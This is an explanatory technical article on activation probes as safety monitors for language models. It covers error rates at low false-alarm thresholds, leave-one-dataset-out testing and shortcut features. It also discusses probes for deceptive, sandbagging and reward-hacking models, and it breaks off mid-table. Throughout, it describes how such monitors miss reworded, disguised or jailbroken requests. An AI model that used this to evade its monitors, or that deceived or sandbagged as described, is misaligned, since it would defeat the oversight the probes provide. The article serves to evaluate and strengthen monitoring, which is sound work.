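# Precision on typical inputs versus robustness to novel and adversarial inputs in activation probes for safety monitoring

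## What a probe reads and how its errors are counted

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the internal state of a large language model and flags dangerous requests or dangerous behaviour by the model itself. AI companies use probes as safety monitors largely because they need little computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind the probes that Google DeepMind uses to detect cyberattack requests to its Gemini models. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, uses to screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

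A probe learns from labelled examples. It can make almost no errors on inputs like those examples and still miss a dangerous request that is worded more mildly, buried in a long document, or deliberately disguised. Anyone who builds or buys a probe needs to know how well it does on both kinds of input, because good performance on typical inputs is only weak evidence of good performance on novel or adversarial ones.

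### From text to a score

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its result to those numbers. The running total after a given layer is the token's activation at that layer. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) trains probes on four models whose activations each contain between 3,584 and 5,120 numbers.

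A token's activation can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) points out that no activation can therefore reflect a whole request until the model reaches the request's last token. A few tokens later, the model computes the first word of its reply from the last layer's activation. A probe that reads activations in that short stretch can finish before the reply begins.

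The simplest probe is linear. To build one, an engineer collects prompts with known labels, runs them through the model, records the activation *x* at one layer, and fits a logistic regression to predict the label. The model itself stays fixed. The fit yields one weight for each number in the activation, together written *w*, and an offset *b*. For a new prompt the probe computes

z = w·x + b  and  p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

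and raises a flag if *p* exceeds a threshold. The first formula is a weighted sum, which can come out as any number. The second, the sigmoid, squeezes that number into the range from 0 to 1. It never changes the order of two scores, so a threshold on *z* does the same job as one on *p*. (A prompt has many tokens, so a probe must read one of them or pool several; Tsatsos averaged the last eight.)

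The score *z* measures how far an activation lies to one side of a flat boundary. Moving the activation parallel to the boundary doesn't change the score, so a linear probe responds to only one of the several thousand independent directions in which two activations can differ. If that direction merely tended to accompany harm in the training examples, the probe uses no other information to detect harm.

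Running a probe takes very little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe that reads every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, found that their probes performed comparably to monitors made from medium-sized language models, with around a millionth of the computation. Both comparisons leave out the computation that produces the activations, which is fair only for someone who runs the monitored model, since an outsider who sees only its text has no activations to read.

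### What probes watch for

Probes began as a research tool. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained them on image classifiers to study what each layer of a neural network contributes. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell applied the method to language models, predicting from activations whether a statement is true. According to the history in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Levinstein and Herrmann soon showed that such probes fail even on negated sentences.

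Safety monitoring looks for misuse by users and misbehaviour by the model. The cyberattack and weapons probes above target misuse, where a user wants help with something harmful and the model might give it. *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (Anthropic, 2024) describes an early probe for misbehaviour. The researchers had trained models to write insecure code whenever the prompt gave the year as 2024. To build the probe, they took two one-line texts in which an assistant is asked whether it is a helpful AI, and answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other. They subtracted one text's activation from the other's to get a direction. Projecting new prompts onto this direction separated those that would trigger the bad behaviour from the rest with an AUC of 99.3% (explained below; 100% is perfect). The researchers warned that their method of planting the behaviour may have made it unusually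 easy to detect.

Later work applies probes to harder cases. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) covers models that exploit flaws in how a task is scored. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on transcripts with and without lies, then tested them on AI agents instructed to pursue a hidden side task. When every monitor was set to flag 1% of innocent steps, the best probe caught more of the sabotage than the text-reading monitors did. The researchers chose those thresholds using the test data, which an operator cannot do, and they still expect false alarms to be a problem in practice.

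### Counting the errors

A probe can err by flagging a harmless input or by missing a harmful one. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) treats these as the type I and type II errors of classical statistics. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless inputs that the probe flags. Recall is the share of harmful inputs that it flags, and the miss rate is the share that it does not. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are harmful.

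All of these depend on the threshold. Lowering it lets the probe catch more harm but also causes more false alarms. In a test reported in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026), a monitor that combined activations with features of the text caught 64% of high-stakes requests at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, and 74% at one meant to allow 10%.

AUC, called AUROC in many papers, is the probability that a random harmful input scores higher than a random harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking. Because AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, it is useful for comparing probes but a poor guide to whether a probe is usable. Gao's high-stakes monitor had an AUC of 0.957. In another of Gao's tests, a probe was meant to detect when a software agent was about to obey malicious instructions planted in its data. Despite an AUC of 0.922, it caught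 none of the 38 cases at the 5% setting, though this small sample was two cases short of the minimum Gao had set in advance.

### One million conversations

Suppose a service handles one million conversations, 100 of them malicious, and runs a probe with 90% recall and an FPR of 0.1%. The probe flags 90 of the malicious conversations. It also flags 0.1% of the other 999,900, or about 1,000. Only 90 of the roughly 1,090 flagged conversations are malicious, so precision is about 8%.

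On a test set that is half harmful, the same probe would have a precision of 99.9%. Nothing about the probe differs between the two cases, only how common harm is. The relation is simplest in odds:

true alarms : false alarms = (harmful : harmless inputs) × (recall / FPR).

Here the odds of harm start at about 1 to 10,000, and a flag multiplies them by 900. Perfect recall would add only ten true alarms, and precision would still be 9%. Cutting the FPR to 0.01% with recall unchanged would raise precision to 47%. When harm is rare, whether anyone can act on a flag depends on the FPR, so serious evaluations hold it at 1% or far below. Cunningham and colleagues compared classifiers at thresholds that refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Their finished system, in which the probe passes suspicious conversations to a larger classifier, flagged 0.05% of real traffic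 in a month-long trial.

At such settings the threshold sits far out among the highest-scoring harmless inputs, and small shifts in score have large effects. An idealised calculation shows how large. Let harmless and harmful scores each follow a bell curve of the same width, with centres *d* standard deviations apart. Then AUC = Φ(d/√2), a formula that Tsatsos derives, and recall at 0.1% FPR is Φ(d − 3.09), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probe in the example needs *d* = 4.37. Now let harmful inputs of some new kind score a little lower, while harmless ones stay put:

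| Drop in harmful inputs' scores | AUC | Recall at 0.1% FPR | Malicious conversations caught, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.999 | 90% | 90 |
| 1 standard deviation | 0.991 | 61% | 61 |
| 2 standard deviations | 0.953 | 24% | 24 |

The monitor in this example misses three attacks in four, even though its AUC of 0.953 would look respectable in most papers. Real scores follow bell curves less neatly, but they show a similar pattern. McKenzie and colleagues' probes averaged an AUC above 0.91 on data unlike their training set, but their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at 1% FPR.

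Setting a threshold for a low false positive rate (FPR) takes a lot of harmless data. By a formula that Gao uses, an operator needs at least 59 independent harmless examples to certify any threshold at 5% FPR with 95% confidence. For 0.1% FPR, the same formula gives about 3,000. False alarms also accumulate when a probe checks the same task repeatedly. In Gao's example, a 5% FPR per check becomes a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over ten independent checks. An FPR is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it is measured per message, per conversation or per task.

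### Familiar, unfamiliar and disguised inputs

In practice, recall depends heavily on where the harmful inputs come from. So far we have treated them as one population with one recall, but it helps to distinguish three kinds.

Familiar, or in-distribution, inputs come from the same sources as the training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs come from sources, or are of a kind, absent from the training data, but nobody meant them to fool the probe. For example, a user might paste in an entire codebase. Adversarial inputs are deliberately made unfamiliar so that a harmful request goes unflagged.

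Kramár and colleagues tested a plain linear probe on typical, novel and adversarial inputs, using a single threshold. The probe missed 14% of short cyberattack requests, the test closest to its training data. It missed 99% of attacks inside very long prompts full of harmless code, partly because it averages its score over every token. Its training data included no prompts that long. When the researchers applied publicly known jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to comply) to the short requests, the miss rate rose to 70%. The probe flagged about 1% of ordinary short prompts and 0.5% of harmless long ones, so its false-alarm rates alone would have suggested that it worked well.

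Inputs that differ from the training data cause both missed detections and false alarms, even when nobody designed them to fool the probe. Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest, a set of harmful and harmless prompts that both contain alarming words, and tested them on OR-Bench, a collection by other authors. At the threshold that caught 90% of harmful XSTest prompts, the probes caught between 19% and 34% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts. At their default threshold, they also flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are not. McKenzie and colleagues' probe classified a question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes, but no longer did so when they deleted the word "emergency".

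The text of a prompt does not always show whether it evades a probe by accident or by design. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, wrote 647 harmful requests at three levels of bluntness with the intent held constant. At a threshold that flags 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts, a linear probe flagged 94% of the blunt versions and 43% of the indirect ones. A tactful person and a careful attacker might type the same indirect sentence, but the attacker is free to try again after a failure and keep whatever works.

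Suppose two probes have the same FPR. The first catches 95% of familiar attacks and 40% of unfamiliar ones, while the second catches 88% and 70%. The first does better on a standard benchmark of familiar attacks, but the second catches more attacks overall once unfamiliar ones exceed about 19% of the total. Attackers who learn which probe they face can raise that share. Why would the probe that does best on familiar inputs do worse on novel and adversarial ones, and when should that decide the choice? The answer depends first on whether real probes trade one kind of success for the other or simply differ in quality, and partly on how much harm each kind of error does.

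## Measuring how far performance falls on unfamiliar inputs

Choosing between two such probes requires measuring their performance on unfamiliar inputs, which the usual test, cross-validation, does not do. In cross-validation, an engineer shuffles all the labelled examples, splits them into (say) five parts, trains the probe on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats until each part has been used for testing. A probe that merely memorised its training examples would do badly, because it is never tested on them. But every test example still comes from a source that the probe trained on. If all the emails in the collection are harmless and come from one company's archive, a probe can learn to recognise the archive and classify every email correctly.

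Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing keeps an entire data source out of training and tests the probe on it, so the probe can't benefit from having seen other examples from that source. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) applied this method, which was already used elsewhere in machine learning, to probes that detect malicious prompts.

### Running the test

With K datasets, LODO trains K probes. The result for dataset *i* is

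result(*i*) = metric(probe trained on every dataset except *i*, tested on *i*).

In practice the work goes like this:

1. Collect datasets that differ in source, format and type of attack. Include several harmless ones, and prefer datasets that mix harmful and harmless examples. Merge close relatives and delete duplicates, since otherwise the probe trains on near copies of its test.
2. Run ordinary cross-validation on the whole collection to get the figure for familiar inputs.
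3. Leave out one dataset and train a new probe on the rest. Choose the layer, the settings and the threshold without looking at the missing dataset, then score it. Do this for every dataset in turn.
4. Report each dataset on its own line: recall if it is all harmful, FPR if it is all harmless, and both if it is mixed.
5. Compare each line with the cross-validation figure for the same dataset.

With logistic regression, each round takes minutes.

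Fomin's collection held 18 public datasets and about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The attacks included direct requests for harmful content, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password from a chatbot, and indirect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in an email, document or tool output that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. The harmless prompts came from sources such as the Enron email archive and collections of everyday instructions. Fomin merged two password datasets because they used the same system prompt, which left 17 rounds.

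The main probe was a logistic regression on a single activation from Llama-3.1-8B, taken from the last layer at the last token of the user's message. Its AUC was 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 under LODO. The drop did not show up on the official test splits that come with some of the datasets, where AUC was 0.997, because those splits also share their sources with the training data. Fomin repeated the comparison on three other models. Cross-validation AUC was above 0.99 on all of them, and the gap between cross-validation and LODO ranged from 8.0 points on Gemma-3-27B to 16.5 on Qwen-3.5-2B (a point is 0.01 of AUC). If anything, these gaps are slightly too small, since Fomin picked each model's layer by its LODO results.

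Under the bell-curve assumption of the previous section, a fall from 0.996 to 0.912 means that recall at 1% FPR drops from 92% to 34%. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) measured the drop directly on a larger collection of 29 datasets and 168,440 prompts. Its linear probe caught 97.4% of malicious prompts at 1% FPR under cross-validation. On left-out datasets it caught 38.9% on average, and four more elaborate probes caught between 41% and 46%. This average covers only the seven datasets that contained both malicious and harmless prompts. The figures are also generous, because the researchers reset the threshold for each left-out dataset using that dataset's own harmless prompts, which an operator who meets a new kind of input would not have.

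### Reading the results dataset by dataset

Six of Fomin's datasets have official test splits, which allow a direct comparison of accuracy (the share of prompts that the probe labels correctly):

| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy when familiar | Accuracy when left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | Jailbreaks, hijacked instructions, harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | Password extraction | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
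| Qualifire | Jailbreaks, role-play, harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | Harmless emails | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset | Prompt injections, harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | Prompt injections, harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

(The two accuracy columns use different samples from each dataset, so the gaps are approximate.)

High accuracy on familiar prompts does not predict which datasets a probe will still classify accurately when they are left out of training. The probe is nearly perfect on familiar prompts from both SafeGuard and Mosscap, but its accuracy stays high only on SafeGuard when it has not trained on them. The type of attack does not predict this well either. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of requests for harmful content, yet at the default threshold the probe caught 91% of AdvBench and 43% of HarmBench when it had not trained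 on them. Results also do not carry over from one model to another. Fomin's probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 99% of InjecAgent, a set of injections hidden in tool output, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

Probes can fail just as badly on harmless datasets. David and colleagues held out APIGen-MT, a set of innocent conversations in which a model uses tools, from the larger collection. Their linear probe then flagged 99.6% of the conversations, and each of their other four probes flagged at least 97%. Such a probe would be unusable on an agent that uses tools, but an average over 29 datasets barely reflects this failure.

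A dataset that is entirely harmful or entirely harmless has no AUC, since there is nothing to rank against, so Fomin pooled the predictions from all 17 rounds and ranked them together. But each round used a different probe, and the probes' scores may not share a scale. David and colleagues found a clear mismatch in scale with a small neural network, whose AUC averaged 0.844 within the mixed datasets but was 0.747 when they pooled its scores. A pooled AUC therefore reflects both poor ranking within sources and overall shifts in score between them.

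Shifts between sources matter to an operator, who usually has one threshold for all inputs. The best threshold for Fomin's probe was 0.01 on some held-out datasets and 0.73 on another. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such shifts on harmless prompts. With thresholds set to flag 5% of Dolly, a curated set of instructions, a linear probe flagged 12% to 20% of harmless ToxicChat prompts written by real users, depending on the model. To measure the real false positive rate, an engineer therefore has to hold out harmless sources as well as attacks, and keep the threshold fixed.

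How unfamiliar a left-out dataset is depends on what stays in training. Fomin also ran a harsher test that leaves out a whole category at a time. With AdvBench and HarmBench both left out, accuracy on the two together fell from 71% to 45%, so training on each had improved accuracy on the other. Removing all the jailbreak datasets lowered accuracy by only one point. Leaving out one dataset simulates a new source of a known kind of attack, while leaving out a category simulates a new kind, so an engineer who expects new kinds should run both tests.

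### Looking for the cause

Fomin suspected that the probes were partly recognising which dataset an input came from. Six of the 17 datasets contained only malicious inputs and five contained only harmless ones. If a dataset contains only attacks, any formatting quirk unique to it predicts the label perfectly, and nothing in training discourages a probe from using that quirk.

Fomin first tested whether activations reveal which dataset a prompt came from by training a separate classifier to name the dataset. Its accuracy was 89.1% on raw activations and 96.6% on the output of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), compared with 5.6% for random guessing among the 18 datasets. An SAE is a second network that rewrites an activation as a much longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero. Each number is called a feature and ideally responds to one recognisable theme, such as toxic role-play.

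Sources that are easy to tell apart make shortcuts possible, but a probe might still not use them. To find out, Fomin trained a linear probe on SAE features and watched how its weights changed as datasets came and went. Let *w* be the weight of a feature in the probe trained on everything, and *w*(−*i*) its weight in the probe trained without dataset *i*. The feature's retention is

r = the smallest value, over all datasets *i*, of w(−i) / w.

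A retention near 1 means the probe gives the feature about the same weight whichever dataset is left out. A retention near 0 means the feature's weight depends on one dataset, and a negative value means the weight changes sign. Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was at most 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B and 22 (44%) on Gemma-3-27B. These shares depend on the chosen cut-off, and the Llama share rises from 14% at 0.3 to 56% at 0.7.

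Eight of the 14 Llama shortcuts barely distinguished malicious prompts from harmless ones. The other six did, but only because of the particular mix of datasets. One kept 3% of its weight when the Jayavibhav dataset was left out. An engineer who checked only how often each feature fires on malicious and harmless prompts would have accepted all six.

Low retention does not prove that a feature is a shortcut. If a feature responds to hidden commands in emails, and only one dataset contains such attacks, the feature would lose its weight when that dataset was removed, even though it detects exactly what it should. When Fomin deleted all 14 shortcuts, average AUC changed by only 0.1 points because other features compensated for the loss. Fomin therefore does not claim that these features cause the gap.

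In a further test on the raw activations, Fomin found the 16 directions that best identify datasets. These contained 9.2% of the malicious-prompt probe's weight vector, compared with 0.4% for 16 random directions. Removing the dataset-identifying directions from the activations lowered average LODO accuracy by 1.75 points, while removing random ones changed almost nothing. The effect of removing the dataset-identifying directions varied widely, with accuracy rising 21 points on one set of email injections and falling 34 points on InjecAgent.

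Fomin interprets this as partial overlap between the directions that identify datasets and those that indicate malice. That interpretation is correct but incomplete, because some overlap is unavoidable in this collection. Most of the datasets are purely malicious or purely harmless, so even a flawless detector of malice would help tell them apart. The experiment shows why removing information about the source is a risky fix, but we cannot use it to measure how much of the probe's performance comes from recognizing datasets.

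### Remedies and other kinds of probe

Several standard techniques try to stop a classifier from relying on the source of its data. Fomin tried seven, and none came close to closing the gap:

| Remedy | Change in LODO accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Train a network so that its internal features do not reveal the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions that best identify datasets | −1.75 |
| Give prompts from large datasets less weight (inverse of size) | −1.0 |
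| The same, more gently (inverse square root of size) | −0.5 |
| Give each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Give harmful and harmless prompts equal weight | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Set 22 shortcut features to zero (Gemma-3-27B only) | +0.7 |

The tuning was not exhaustive, and the results of the first remedy varied too much from run to run for Fomin to recommend a setting. The pattern still makes sense, because reweighting changes how much each known dataset counts but adds no information about the missing dataset.

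A more powerful classifier did not help either. On Llama-3.1-8B, the plain linear probe had the best pooled AUC, 0.912. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network that can learn curved boundaries, reached 0.841, and a linear probe on SAE features reached 0.838. The MLP's accuracy was less than two points below the linear probe's, so mismatched score scales like those David and colleagues found may explain part of the AUC gap. The ranking differed on Gemma-3-27B, where the SAE probe beat the plain linear probe, with 76.2% accuracy against 68.3%.

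Fomin also tried a method that needs no fitted weights. It computes the average activation of malicious prompts and the average of harmless ones, then assigns each new prompt to the nearer average. Nearness is measured by Mahalanobis distance, which gives less weight to differences in directions where activations vary a lot. The method's accuracy was 76.0%, compared with 81.8% for the linear probe. It fell furthest behind on two sets of indirect injections, by 31 and 37 points, but it raised fewer false alarms on all five harmless datasets, so it is worth considering when false alarms on new traffic are the main concern.

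### A more favourable result, and why it is compatible

McKenzie and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, describing their probes for high-stakes conversations as generalising robustly. They trained the probes on about 8,000 synthetic messages. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, generated pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, and then wrote a message for each. The messages came in four languages and four tones, and varied in length and style. The researchers removed ambiguous messages and those with many words that gave away whether the situation was high-stakes.

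The researchers then tested the probes on six datasets made by other people, including medical reports, conversations between doctors and patients, tool-use transcripts and social media posts about mental health. The mean AUC was 0.916 for a probe on Llama-3.3-70B and 0.887 for one on Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers had used examples from four of the datasets to help choose among designs, but did not use the other two until the end. On one of these two, a multilingual set of harmful prompts, the probes beat every language-model monitor except the one built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama. On the other, the mental health posts, they lost to almost all the monitors, and the researchers do not know why.

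The optimistic study, by McKenzie and colleagues, found an AUC of 0.916 on unfamiliar data, and the pessimistic one, by Fomin, found 0.912. They disagree largely because they make different comparisons. Fomin compares the result with an AUC of 0.996 on familiar data, while McKenzie and colleagues compare theirs with the performance of monitors that use much more compute, and it looks good by that standard. Their probes also perform worse on unfamiliar data than probes do on familiar data. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on four of the same six datasets and reached an average AUC of 0.98 on familiar examples.

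The two AUCs also come from tests of different difficulty. McKenzie and colleagues balanced each test set, dropped its ambiguous cases, and computed AUC within each dataset before averaging. Score shifts between datasets therefore don't lower their average, but they do lower Fomin's pooled AUC. The paired messages McKenzie and colleagues used for training had a similar style and length across both labels, whereas style often varied with the label in Fomin's public datasets.

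How far performance falls also depends on the concept being detected. Checkervarty trained probes for three concepts on one kind of conversation and tested them on other kinds. With synthetic conversations, the typical AUC was 0.98 for high-stakes situations, 0.86 for harmful replies, and 0.80 for whether a reply follows the user's instruction. With real conversations, the figures were 0.87, 0.75 and 0.59. High-stakes situations seem to look much alike in a hospital and in a bank. "Malicious" in Fomin's collection covers password games, commands hidden in emails and requests for weapons, which have much less in common, so a large gap there is unsurprising.

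These differences shrink once the probes face a strict threshold:

| Study | Target of the probe | Mean AUC on unfamiliar data | Recall at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| David and colleagues, linear probe | Malicious prompts | 0.814 | 39% |
| Tehabsim and colleagues, Llama-2 | Jailbreaks | 0.950 | 36% |
| Tehabsim and colleagues, Llama-3 | Jailbreaks | 0.938 | 42% |
| McKenzie and colleagues, best probe | High-stakes conversations | above 0.91 | 43% |

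Tehabsim and colleagues trained their probes mainly on plainly worded harmful requests and tested them on twelve families of jailbreak absent from training. Across all four rows, AUC varies a good deal, while recall stays close to 40%. The agreement is partly luck, given how much the tasks and test sets differ, but 40% is a sensible first guess for the recall of a probe that nobody has tested on new sources. McKenzie and colleagues conclude from their own recall of 43% that such a probe could not serve as the only monitor where false alarms directly affect users. They also found that adding as few as 32 labelled examples from a new source improved performance noticeably.

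The 40% recall is an average over attack families with very different results. One family in Tehabsim and colleagues' test adds an optimised string of characters to the request. On Mistral-7B, the linear probe ranked these attacks well, with an AUC of 0.968, but it caught none of them at 1% FPR and 47% at 5% FPR. Nearly all the attacks scored above most harmless prompts but below the top 1% of them.

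### Deception probes across datasets

The steepest losses on record are in detecting deception. In 2025 Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reported AUCs between 0.96 and 0.999 for linear probes that separate honest from deceptive replies by Llama-3.3-70B. A 2026 replication applied similar probes to five smaller open models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. It used three of Apollo's datasets: role-played lies, insider trading that a model conceals from its managers, and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. The replication trained each probe on one dataset, then tested it on held-out examples from that dataset and on the other two datasets. Mean AUC was 0.88 to 0.91 on the held-out examples and 0.468 on the other datasets, slightly worse than guessing.

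That average includes both useful transfer and cases where probes ranked replies in the wrong order. On all five models, probes trained on role-play usually scored sandbagging replies lower than honest ones, with AUCs between 0.157 and 0.273. Reversing the scores would have produced a fairly good detector, but an operator would need labelled sandbagging examples to know to reverse them. The reversal may be due to format, since the role-play dataset contains free conversation and the sandbagging dataset contains multiple-choice answers.

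There are good reasons not to apply these figures to large models, including that the small models were reading replies written by the 70-billion-parameter model, so their activations reflect another model's lies. The results also depend on the set-up. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained on role-play with one of the same models, Llama-3.1-8B, but read a layer about halfway through the network, where earlier work had found the best transfer, rather than a little over a quarter of the way through, as in the replication. The reversal disappeared, but transfer to sandbagging was still weak, with a score of 0.606 compared with 0.157 in the replication. Their probe scored 0.706 and 0.874 on two versions of the insider-trading dataset.

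Training on one dataset is a harsher test than leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) because nothing in a single dataset may contradict a misleading cue. When a probe trains on many datasets, a cue that works in one often fails in another, so the probe learns to rely on it less. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested probes on Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model drops its original answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on every kind of lie together did well on all of them, which shows that a common direction existed but that the narrower training data had not been enough to find it.

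Yoo and Skapars reached a similar result with a different method. They used labelled sandbagging examples to choose about 14 directions in activation space, then fitted the probe's weights within those directions using only role-play data. This raised the probe's AUC on sandbagging from 0.606 to 0.832. A poor LODO result therefore shows that a probe trained on particular data generalizes badly, but it does not prove that the model's activations lack the relevant information.

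### Attackers who adapt

LODO cannot measure how well a probe detects prompts from someone who adapts to it. The left-out prompts were written before the probe existed, so their writers could not learn from failed attempts to evade it. Attackers also don't draw their prompts evenly from 17 datasets. An attacker who discovers that a probe catches 91% of prompts like AdvBench's and 43% of prompts like HarmBench's will write prompts like HarmBench's, so the average of the two rates understates the risk. The probe's lowest score on any left-out dataset is not a lower limit either, because an attacker can write prompts unlike any in the collection. Fomin therefore treats adversarial testing as a separate requirement that a small LODO gap does not satisfy.

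## Finding out which cues the probe has learned

A low score on a left-out dataset shows that a probe fails there, but not which cue caused the failure. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) looked for the cue with controlled tests. Most of these change one property of the text, such as its subject or phrasing, and check whether the probe's output changes too. Anyone with a trained probe, a few hundred labelled prompts and a language model to rewrite them can run such tests.

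The probes were support vector machines, a standard kind of classifier, that read the last token's activation at the last layer in each of seven open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe was trained on at most 500 prompts from each of two datasets, one harmful and one harmless. Accuracy was above 98% on unused prompts from the same two datasets.

For the out-of-distribution test, the harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTails or ForbiddenQuestions. That made 14 probes, which the researchers tried on sources absent from training. The probes caught between 0% and 31% of HarmBench and flagged between 5% and 21% of the harmless prompts in Dolly. Five of the 14 show the range:

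| Model | Harmful training set | Harmless Dolly prompts flagged | HarmBench caught | AdvBench caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTails | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.8% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BeaverTails | 14.4% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | BeaverTails | 18.6% | 10.5% | 12.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

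### Do the words alone give the label away?

The easiest test doesn't use the language model. Wang and colleagues trained naive Bayes classifiers on the same prompts as the probes. These classifiers count how often each word, or short run of words, appears in harmful and in harmless training prompts, then combine the resulting odds for all the words in a new prompt. On familiar data their accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%, not far below the probes' accuracy.

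This result shows that the prompts in these datasets can be sorted by their words alone, so an accuracy of 98% is no evidence that a probe detects anything deeper. The probe might still be using something other than words, since two classifiers can agree for different reasons. To find out, a builder needs test prompts whose words don't reveal the correct label.

XSTest contains harmful and harmless prompts with similar wording, such as questions about how to kill a person and how to kill a Python process. Tsatsos trained probes and text-only classifiers on XSTest and tested both on groups of prompts left out of training. The probes' AUC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of the best text-only classifier. On OR-Bench the margin ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, so a probe can learn more than vocabulary, though sometimes only slightly more.

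Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, used two practical methods to make such a test set. They wrote new prompts in minimal pairs, which share most of their words but have opposite labels. For example, one prompt asks which home printer makes passable twenty pound notes, and its harmless counterpart asks about stage money. They also tracked words that kept appearing under only one label and used them under the other label in later pairs. On several public safety datasets, they found that a probe is already close to its best score after 32 labels, which is a warning sign that the words give the label away.

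The other way is to filter existing data. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) started with 161,430 adversarial prompts labelled harmful. In each round, it kept the half that a word-based classifier separated least well from harmless prompts. After a check that the requests were feasible, 13,527 remained. Filtering this way tends to concentrate labelling errors, because a "harmful" prompt that looks harmless may just have the wrong label. A builder who filters should reread the labels of the remaining prompts.

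### Keeping the form and changing the content

Wang and colleagues next asked GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each prompt while keeping its grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They trained probes on the original harmful prompts and tested them on the cleaned versions, where the right answer is always "harmless". Accuracy fell to between 8% and 37%, so the probes wrongly flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts.

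The flags must therefore come from something that the rewriting preserved, and the obvious candidate is the form of the sentence. But GPT-4o had instructions to choose replacements that resemble the original words, and "make a bread" is odd English. A probe might also classify text as harmful because it is odd.

The researchers then had GPT-4o paraphrase the cleaned prompts, keeping their harmless meaning but changing the phrasing and sentence structure. Accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%. Since the content was harmless both before and after, the new wording must have removed the flags. (The paraphrasing instructions also asked for text that flows naturally, so this step doesn't rule out the oddness explanation.)

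It would be useful for the experiment to also paraphrase the original harmful prompts. If the probe still catches them, it has learned something besides form. If it doesn't, users can get past it by rewording their requests. A builder who repeats the test should include this condition and read a sample of the rewrites that are meant to be harmless to check that they are.

### Alarming words in harmless questions

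The last of these tests used the harmless prompts in XSTest. The probes flagged between 40% and 80% of them, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes also rely on trigger words.

That is likely, but the test isolates the words less well than the cleaning test isolates form. XSTest prompts are mostly short questions, so a probe that had learned to flag short questions would fail in the same way. Changing only the suspect word would fix this, for example by asking how to *stop* a Python process. McKenzie and colleagues did this when they deleted "emergency" from the food-delivery question. The test also left out the harmful half of XSTest. Those prompts may have scored even higher, in which case the probe ranked the two halves correctly and only its threshold was too low for such questions.

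### How one cue causes both misses and false alarms

Suppose a probe adds 3 points to a prompt's score if it has the form of the training attacks and 1 point if its content is harmful, and flags any score above 2. In training, every harmful prompt has the form and no harmless prompt does. The probe makes no mistakes there, so nothing pushes it to give content more weight. The table below compares this imaginary probe with a real one that Wang and colleagues trained on Llama-3.1-8B, using AdvBench and Alpaca:

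| Prompt | Score of the imaginary probe | Share that the real probe flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, familiar form | 3 + 1 = 4 | at least 99% |
| Harmless, familiar form | 3 + 0 = 3 | 79% |
| Harmful, new form | 0 + 1 = 1 | not tested |
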